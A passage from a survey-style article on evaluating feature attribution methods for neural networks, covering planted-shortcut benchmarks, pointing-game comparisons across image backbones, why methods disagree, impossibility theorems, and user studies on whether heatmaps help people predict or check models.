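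| Input × gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 runs | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length is the length of the gradient vector for a token's embedding. On BERT, it found at least 96% of the planted tokens in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaging that vector's entries gave poor results, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. On the LSTM, gradient length usually found only about half of the tokens in a pair.

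Input × gradient did much worse than gradient length on BERT, and normalisation may be part of the reason. BERT normalises the sum of a token's embedding and its position vector, and input × gradient scores just before a normalisation step add up to zero. The embedding's score and the score of the rest of the sum must therefore cancel out, however important the word is.

For Integrated Gradients, the baseline mattered more than the number of steps. On IMDb with one planted token, the method scored 0.99 on BERT with the mask token as the baseline but 0.28 with the padding token, which fills up short texts. With a baseline of zeros, its results on BERT were identical to those of input × gradient in all nine combinations. Bastings and colleagues take this to mean that extra steps make no difference. But such exact agreement is surprising for a non-linear model and could be due to a software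 error.

LIME usually worked better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

They recommend gradient length for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. The evidence comes from one training run per model and from tokens with no other use in the language. A shortcut based on an ordinary word such as "not" may be harder to find. Gradient length also has no sign, so it can show that a word matters but not which class the word favours.

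### Altered photographs and beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, by planting features in photographs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random and altered only images in the positive class. They changed part of the image by blurring it, shifting its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and nearly all of the attribution for these models should have fallen in the altered region.

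SHAP came closest, with 69% of its absolute attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average. No method was reliable for every kind of alteration. Methods usually detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a heatmap for a negative prediction could easily mislead. No method consistently gave harder-to-see alterations as much attribution as obvious ones, as it should have if the model relied on them equally.

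The expected answer is clearest for watermarks. It is less clear for an unusually bright region, because a model may have to compare the region with its surroundings to detect it, in which case pixels outside the region should also get some credit. Adding up absolute scores also lets small amounts of noise across a large background contribute heavily to the total.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer predicted these labels with over 97% accuracy, yet only 8.6% of its attention fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. This is strong evidence against reading such attention weights as word importance. The attention layer may still have used information from the articles, since an LSTM mixes information between words.

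### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images of cartoon birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail.

Removing a part such as the beak leaves a complete picture of a bird without a beak, not a picture with a grey patch. For half of the training images, Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. The model's training had therefore included birds with missing parts before the test.

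The table shows three results for ViT-B/16. The first combines several checks on whether a method marks the parts that identify the species and leaves out the irrelevant ones. The second is the average rank correlation between a part's attribution and the fall in the logit when that part is removed. The third uses explanations for two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and measures how often the method favours the right pair of parts. Guessing would give 0.50 on this third measure.

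| Method | Marks the right parts | Correlation with part removal | Distinguishes species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.52 | not class-specific |
| Chefer and colleagues' first method | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

Most methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Chefer and colleagues' method had the best overall score on this model, 0.86, followed by Integrated Gradients with 0.82. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the transformer, the score of Integrated Gradients changed by 0.035, so the order of the top two is uncertain. On the convolutional network VGG16, Grad-CAM came first.

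The correlation test removes one part at a time, so it can miss parts that duplicate each other's evidence, as leave-one-out scores can. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats the model as if it processed each part separately.

*ConEx* (October 2026) still uses this protocol, with the same five parts, to evaluate a new method. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) warns against using the protocol alone when a method is itself built on part removal, since the method and the test then measure the same thing. For its main comparison, it uses filling in a part from its surroundings and replacing the part's texture, neither of which played a role in building the method.

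*AttributionLab* (2023) also uses fully synthetic settings, and acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on it. A method that fails on cartoon birds has a clear problem, but success there is weaker evidence that it works on photographs.

### Does the heatmap fall on the object?

Photographs seldom come with a known answer, so many researchers test whether the heatmap falls on the labelled object. The *pointing game* checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's box or outline. The *energy* version measures the share of total attribution inside it. A third version, the grid test used on DAVE, checks whether the attribution for a class falls on the right one of four photographs.

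These tests assume that the model uses the object, so if the model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap gets a low score. A grid of photographs avoids part of this problem, because the water is in the boat photograph too. But Hesse and colleagues point out that such a grid may be outside the model's training distribution.

Different localisation tests can favour different methods. On ViT-B, Wróbel and colleagues found that AttnLRP scored higher than LeGrad in the grid test (58.4% against 47.7%), but LeGrad scored higher on the share of attribution inside the object's box (80.1% against 60.8%). The grid test depends more on separating classes, and the box test on separating an object from its background.

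### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) published *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a comparison of 13 methods on eight image classifiers, or backbones, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. The backbones were:

- **ResNet-50**, a convolutional network
- **ViT-B/16**, the plain vision transformer
- **Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S**, transformers that limit or simplify attention and end in a coarse spatial map
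- **MobileViT-v2**, which combines convolutions with attention
- **EfficientViT-B1 and B2**, which use linear attention instead of a softmax

The table gives pointing-game scores for five of them, based on the object's bounding box. The numbers in brackets are the shares of energy inside the object's exact outline, which Nishankar and colleagues computed for only six methods.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
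|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 (0.44) | 0.65 (0.30) | 0.62 (0.29) | 0.58 (0.28) | 0.66 (0.38) |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 (0.44) | 0.64 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.31) | 0.56 (0.29) | 0.64 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 (0.46) | 0.85 (0.40) | 0.79 (0.37) | 0.70 (0.38) | 0.92 (0.45) |
| VarGrad | 0.98 (0.58) | 0.76 (0.40) | 0.71 (0.39) | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.92 (0.57) |
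| Grad-CAM | 0.98 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.56) | 1.00 (0.51) | 1.00 (0.60) | 0.55 (0.27) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 (0.51) | 0.49 (0.44) | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.43) | 0.56 (0.30) |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and uses random baselines, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients that SmoothGrad averages. The table leaves out attention rollout and AttnLRP because Nishankar and colleagues could apply them only to ViT-B/16, where rollout scored 0.64 and AttnLRP scored 0.83. Rollout needs a class token that attends to the whole image, which the other backbones lack, and the AttnLRP software has no suitable rules for the other transformers' attention.

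A random point would land in the box 61% of the time, because the objects are large and usually near the centre. Grad-CAM's perfect 1.00 on Swin-B is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, and only 0.51 of its energy lies on the object. No method exceeds 0.60 on the energy measure on any backbone, but all beat the 0.18 expected from a random heatmap. Low resolution explains part of the shortfall. Grad-CAM's map for Swin-B has 7 by 7 cells, and an average object covers the area of about nine cells, so the map can't follow its outline. The attribution outside the object also isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may use the background.

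Grad-CAM's highest point on EfficientViT-B2 fell inside the box less often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly that the final map no longer marks the object's location. Grad-CAM++ gives unstable scores on ViT-B/16 because it divides by a sum of higher derivatives that can come close to zero.

#### How well do rankings transfer?

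Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each backbone and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of backbones. The correlations averaged 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

Much of the disagreement comes from linear attention. Without the two EfficientViT models, the published pointing scores give an average correlation of 0.63. For the six methods with energy scores, the average also rises, from 0.37 across all eight backbones to 0.79 without EfficientViT. A ranking from one backbone is therefore somewhat useful for another with a similar design, but it can be badly wrong when the attention mechanism changes.

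The 0.35 is uncertain because many pointing scores are nearly tied. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods score between 0.92 and 0.98, so tiny differences decide their ranks. Some results may also come from a smaller sample than the paper states. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, a pattern that 50 images would produce but 1,000 almost never would.

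The benchmark also used only one random seed. Its backbones range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so it can't separate the effects of design and size. It also converted all scores to absolute values, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. In the "zork" example, this would move "acting" to the top of the leave-one-out ranking, with a score of 3.5 against 2.5 for the planted word.

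The benchmark also measured faithfulness correlation, but the scores ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09 and did not distinguish the methods. Each change to an image altered 224 of its 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, which may have been too few to affect the output measurably. The study found clear differences between methods in where their heatmaps fall and how stable they are, but it provides little evidence about their faithfulness.

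### Matching the method to the architecture

If rankings depend on the backbone, one could choose a method to suit the backbone's design. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested this idea in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They proposed that an explanation is more faithful when it is computed from the parts of the network that carry information to the decision, such as the attention matrices of a plain vision transformer. They recommend Grad-CAM for networks that end in a spatial map, including Swin.

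They trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and ran deletion tests, where a lower area under the curve is better. The first column of results averages three training runs, and the other two columns each use one run per model.

| Model and matched method | Matched method, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Matched method, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
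| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout on ViT-Tiny did best among the matched pairs when deletion set pixels to zero. The pairs differ in both model and method, so either could be responsible. RISE treats every model the same way, and its results were similar across models, which suggests that the methods caused most of the gap. RISE also beat all the matched methods, so reading a network's own attention was not the most faithful option even in this test.

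Blurring the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero changed the ranking and put ResNet18 first. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the natural choice for wafers because it means "no wafer here", while blurring can leave traces of a small defect. They present their findings as specific to the combination of model, method and type of deletion.

They also tried the approach on photographs of manufactured objects, training each model once. Of the four pairs of model and method, Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the best overlap with the marked defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the others) but the worst deletion result (0.770, against 0.413 to 0.671).

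## Why do methods disagree, and what has been proved about their limits?

So far, the word "acting" in the toy review has received a leave-one-out score of −0.5, a Shapley value of −0.06, a weight-times-value score of 0.5 and a RISE score of 1.29. All four calculations are correct. Methods also disagree about real models, and anyone who runs two of them on one prediction has to decide how to interpret the difference.

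### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They mostly meant that the methods differed in the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods.

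The researchers turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* features that two methods have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position. Both measures rank features by absolute size, which can change the result considerably. In the toy review, the products of weight and value (1, 0.5 and 0) and the Shapley values (2.11, −0.06 and −0.56) put the words in the same order when signs are counted. By absolute size, however, the top two words are "superb" and "acting" for the first method and "superb" and "overall" for the second, so feature agreement is only 0.5.

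Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For an LSTM that sorts news into topics, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement, the share of these words that hold the same position in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every later word out of position. Feature agreement, the share of words that appear in both lists in any position, was higher. For example, it was 0.61 between the gradient and input × gradient, compared with about 0.25 for random lists.

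In the image tests, which used the convolutional network ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (rank correlation 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no agreement when they scored pixels (0.001). LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the network's outputs for partly hidden images, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that either is right.

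Transformers seem to have the same problem as these non-transformer models. In the tests described earlier, attention-based scores correlated poorly with gradients on DistilBERT, and Integrated Gradients barely correlated with leave-one-out scores on BERT.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal risk, and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it and input × gradient in 7%. About a third of the time, they justified the choice by the method's theory or how recent it was, and about as often by how well the explanation matched their intuition, which is again plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict,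 and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. But agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, and this training changes the model. On a linear model, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical attributions when they all use a baseline of zero. Training for agreement may therefore work partly by making the model more linear, which helps only if the model still performs the task well enough.

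### Different definitions of a contribution

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices, which most methods make without stating them:

- what it means for a feature to be missing
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs count as close to the original
- the rule for passing relevance back through the network

Two methods that differ in these choices compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers. Sarpong and Commey propose checking for this before reporting a disagreement:

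1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no explanation.

In the toy review, the second check explains why "acting" gets 0.5 from weight times value but −0.06 as a Shapley value. The two methods treat a missing word differently, and they agree when both keep the missing word's attention weight and set its value to 0.

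Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can differ even when both use deletion and are computed exactly for three words (0.83 against 2.11 for "superb"). Under the protocol this is a real disagreement, but neither score is wrong, because they measure different quantities. The protocol can rule out accidental differences, but it can't show which of the remaining scores someone needs.

### Why one score per token is too few

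Some of the disagreement comes from the transformer itself. Many methods treat the output, explicitly or implicitly, as a sum with one term per token. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can't compute such a sum, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output.

The proof uses repeated words. If the input to the toy head is "superb" alone, the output is 4. If the input is "superb superb", each copy gets a weight of 1/2 and the output is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 4 = 4. The attention weights always sum to 1, so averaging identical values returns the same value however many there are. An additive model would output 4, 8 and 12 for one, two and three copies. Adding layers doesn't change the result, because each layer again receives identical vectors.

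The argument simplifies by assuming that the model has no position information. With position information, a transformer could in principle count the words and undo the averaging. A class token also breaks the argument, because its share of the attention shrinks as words are added and so reveals the length of the input. Leemann and colleagues argue that undoing the softmax would be too complicated for a network of reasonable size, so for real transformers the conclusion depends on experiments.

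In one experiment, researchers trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on random sequences from a ten-word vocabulary. Each word had a fixed weight, and the sum of the weights set the log-odds of the label. The researchers then tested the models on inputs that repeated the word "perfect" different numbers of times. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while fully connected networks came close to the correct straight line. This test is partly off-distribution, because sequences of one repeated word almost never occur in such training data. But additive models also failed to match the transformers' outputs on the synthetic dataset.

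Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores. The *value* *v* is what the token would contribute by itself, and the *importance* *s* determines how much weight it gets beside other tokens:

output = Σ *αᵢvᵢ*, with *αᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

The toy head has this form, so SLALOM describes it exactly, and five runs are enough to find the scores. On their own, "superb", "acting" and "overall" give 4, 1 and 0, which are their values. "Superb acting" gives 2, which is only possible with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so "acting" receives twice as much attention as "superb". "Superb overall" also gives 2, so those two words receive equal attention. The scores from these five runs correctly predict 0.67 for "acting overall" and 1.5 for the full review.

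With two scores, we can also see why the methods disagree so much about "acting". It has high importance but low value, and each method reduces these to a single number differently. Attention weights reflect only the importance, weight times value multiplies the two, and leave-one-out scores depend on how the value compares with the head's output.

SLALOM only approximates real models. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each method's scores to predict how the output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, a version of AttnLRP. Part of this advantage may arise because this version of SLALOM learns its scores from the same kind of removal. On a test that uses only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM did no better than SHAP.

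That ranking needs a single number per token, so they score each token as *v* × exp(*s*), which gives 4, 2 and 0 in the toy review. They present this score as proportional to the gradient of the output as a token fades out. But the gradient of their formula is proportional to exp(*s*) × (*v* − output), which gives 2.5, −1 and −1.5. The score leaves out the shift in attention that SLALOM was designed to capture.

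SLALOM also gives a token the same two scores wherever it appears in the text, so it can't represent how "not" changes the meaning of "good". The additive mismatch matters only when someone uses the scores to predict the output for other inputs, not when the scores describe how one sum was formed.

### Questions that complete and linear methods can't settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether slightly increasing one feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

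Their theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Choose a feature, a small range around its current value, and two possible behaviours within that range, such as rising and falling. The theorem needs two conditions:

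- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range.
- The possible models include functions that follow either behaviour inside the range and consist of two straight pieces outside it.

The user decides between the two behaviours from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of a correct decision for models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Then, for any decision rule,

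specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip (0.5 + 0.5) and always answering "rising" (1 + 0) both total 1, so in this worst-case sense the attribution is no better than a guess.

Three functions of one feature show why. Each connects the points in the table with straight lines, and the last line continues past 2. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Behaviour near 2 | Attribution |
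|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | rising | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | falling | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | rising | −2 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. A and B therefore get the same score, although one rises at the input and the other falls. A and C are identical above 1, yet their scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which has no bearing on how the model behaves near the input. Adding more features doesn't help, because a model may ignore all but one of them, and linearity then gives that feature the same score as before.

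The gradient at 2 is 1 for A and C and −1 for B, so it gives the correct answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always correct for small enough changes, although it can be wrong for larger ones.

This theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, but it doesn't prove that, and Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

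The result also covers the worst case over a whole class of models, and training might never produce the models on which the methods fail. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and varied features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which are much finer than patches or words.

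None of these networks was a transformer, and the theorem doesn't apply exactly to transformers. BERT and ViT compute smooth functions, so they can only approximate the sharp corners in the table, but a close approximation would mislead a user just as much. The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out scores because they aren't complete, but these scores do directly measure the effect of removing a token.

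Bilodeau and colleagues also show that someone with a definite question can usually answer it by running the model on suitably changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, any sizeable effect must extend over a range of feature values, so enough random samples will find it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the approach is practical for testing a suspected watermark but not every combination of 196 image patches. Testing the effect of replacing a single word with a particular alternative takes one extra run.

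### Correlated features and retrained models

A more recent theorem concerns what happens when a developer trains the same model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties of a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same ranking for every trained model.
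- **Complete:** it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

A computer-checked proof shows that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for every pair of correlated features, one trained model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it contradicts one of them and is not faithful to it.

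The condition already implies most of the conclusion, because a single ranking can't match two models that differ. It is more informative to ask how often the condition holds. Caraker and colleagues argue, with one informal step, that random training will produce each order half the time when two correlated features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. The order becomes stable if one feature has a sufficiently larger effect than the other, although strongly correlated features need a larger difference.

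They propose training many models, averaging the importance scores and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. They report that with 25 or more models, rankings flip less than 1% of the time. The average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, but it may be wrong about the model in use. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" always appear together in the training texts, and one training run produces a model that uses only "San" while another produces one that uses only "Francisco". The average gives both words equal credit, which is wrong for either model.

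The theorem is about importance averaged over a dataset. Caraker and colleagues extend it to single predictions only in a remark, where they argue that, given an independence assumption, scores for single inputs vary between retrained models at least as much on average as the dataset averages do. Even with this extension, the theorem doesn't rule out a correct explanation of one prediction from one fixed model. They worry that a refused borrower could be given "income" or "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason, depending on the random seed. But if the two models rely on different features, the two different notices are both correct, and the instability is a reason to question the lender's model rather than the attribution method.

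### What to report with an attribution

Because the scores depend on so many choices, Sarpong and Commey propose that a study using them should state ten things:

1. the model, and which of its outputs the scores explain
2. the units scored, and any processing before display, such as taking absolute values
3. the baseline
4. what replaces a missing feature, or which altered inputs the method uses
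5. the path, or how the method samples combinations of features
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it fails
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the method's known failures on this kind of model and data

The third item alone can determine a result, as it did for Integrated Gradients in the tests with planted words. The eighth and ninth items are less reassuring, because nearly any method can pass a randomisation test and researchers can choose a measure of faithfulness that favours their method.

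The list has no separate item for the decision the scores are meant to inform, which Bilodeau and colleagues think should be defined first. A lender could report all ten items for its Shapley values and still use those values to tell an applicant which change would lower the risk score, even though they may not show this.

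## Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

A reader may learn nothing from a list of scores, even a faithful one. Simulatability measures how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The explanations helped if people who saw them predict the outputs on new inputs better than people who didn't.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two forms of simulation, in which people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output after a particular change to that input. If "acting" is removed from the toy review, a reader would predict the new output correctly from the leave-one-out scores but incorrectly from the products of weight and value. The reader could not tell from either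 list that "superb" alone gives 4.

### Film reviews and incomes

An explanation shown next to the test input can reveal the model's output. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations only for a separate set of examples in their forward test. Participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants could not do well by always giving the true label.

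Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers across both forms of the test. One model was a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and the other was a small network that predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned over $50,000. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the table, from an average of 70.7%, but by only 1.0 point on the reviews, from 62.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reviews was about 10 points either way, so LIME may still help with text.

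The result for tabular data is also less certain than it looks. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two datasets, and ten independent comparisons would have about a 13% chance of producing at least one result this strong even if no method worked. Participants always saw the version without explanations first, so practice could also account for some of the gain.

LIME's explanations received the highest average rating on the film reviews, 4.8 out of 7, but they hardly helped people predict the model's output on those reviews. Overall, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the output better after seeing explanations they rated highly.

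In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it as negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04 and assigned 0.91 to the constant term, which suggested that changing the words would make no difference.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit inputs and watch the predictions and explanations change. They still predicted the model's output only slightly better than by guessing, and explanations didn't improve their accuracy, even for a linear model. A linear model's weights are exactly what each word adds, so the explanations were probably correct but hard to use.

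### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The results for images are better on some tasks. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one condition, which avoids the practice effect. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training images and were then tested on seven new ones. Heatmaps appeared only during training.

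In the first of three tasks, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used two plant families with similarly shaped leaves. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The models for the animal photographs were the convolutional networks InceptionV1 and ResNet50.

The table shows utility, which is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps, combined over the three rounds. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement. The control was a map of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier.

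| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted 84% of the husky classifier's outputs in the last round, compared with 63% without heatmaps. No method helped people predict the fox classifier's outputs. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For example, highlighting a patch of snow is enough to show that the classifier relies on snow, but highlighting an ear doesn't show which feature of the ear separates two kinds of fox. In their data, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes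 looked more alike. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the study had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways.

Deletion test results did not predict utility, and the relationship was slightly negative if anything. A method's lead on a deletion test is therefore a poor reason to expect its heatmaps to help anyone. Faithfulness may still be useful to people, because deletion results for these networks also depend on how the model reacts to unnatural images.

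### Spotting the model's mistakes

Users often want to know whether to accept a prediction, which is a different task from predicting the model's output. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Everyone saw the model's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning altered almost invisibly to make the model fail.

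| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a removal method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The model was wrong on two thirds of the images, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%. A map of the most noticeable object, made without using the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM. Heatmaps did help on unaltered ImageNet photographs when results were weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs. The best heatmaps scored 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for confidence alone.

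Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for a heatmap correlated only weakly with whether its users answered correctly (between −0.12 and 0.22). The scores were the pointing game and two measures of overlap with the object's bounding box, so they measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. For a convolutional network that named bird species, people who saw a Grad-CAM heatmap believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. In another test, participants saw heatmaps for four unnamed species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked to pick the species the model had predicted, they succeeded 69% of the time when it was right and 54% when it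 was wrong. A class-specific heatmap would be expected to produce this pattern, because it shows the evidence for a prediction whether or not the prediction is correct.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales. The objection applies mainly to HIVE's studies of models that compare images with stored examples, and matters less when people choose one of four heatmaps.

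Recent studies also show that clinicians can like explanations without benefiting much from them. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally rated heatmaps favourably. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covered, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The explanations led them to change some decisions, and 31% of those changes were for the worse or otherwise incorrect. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, also from 2026, gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they saw. One complained that a heatmap shows where the model is looking but not whether it is confident.

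A more positive study from 2025, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, on screening for early diabetic eye disease. The model adds up evidence from small image patches, so the patches it highlights are part of its computation. The study therefore doesn't show that a heatmap computed after an ordinary transformer's prediction would help.

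### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, as in the husky example. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background identified one class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if adding it switched at most 10%.

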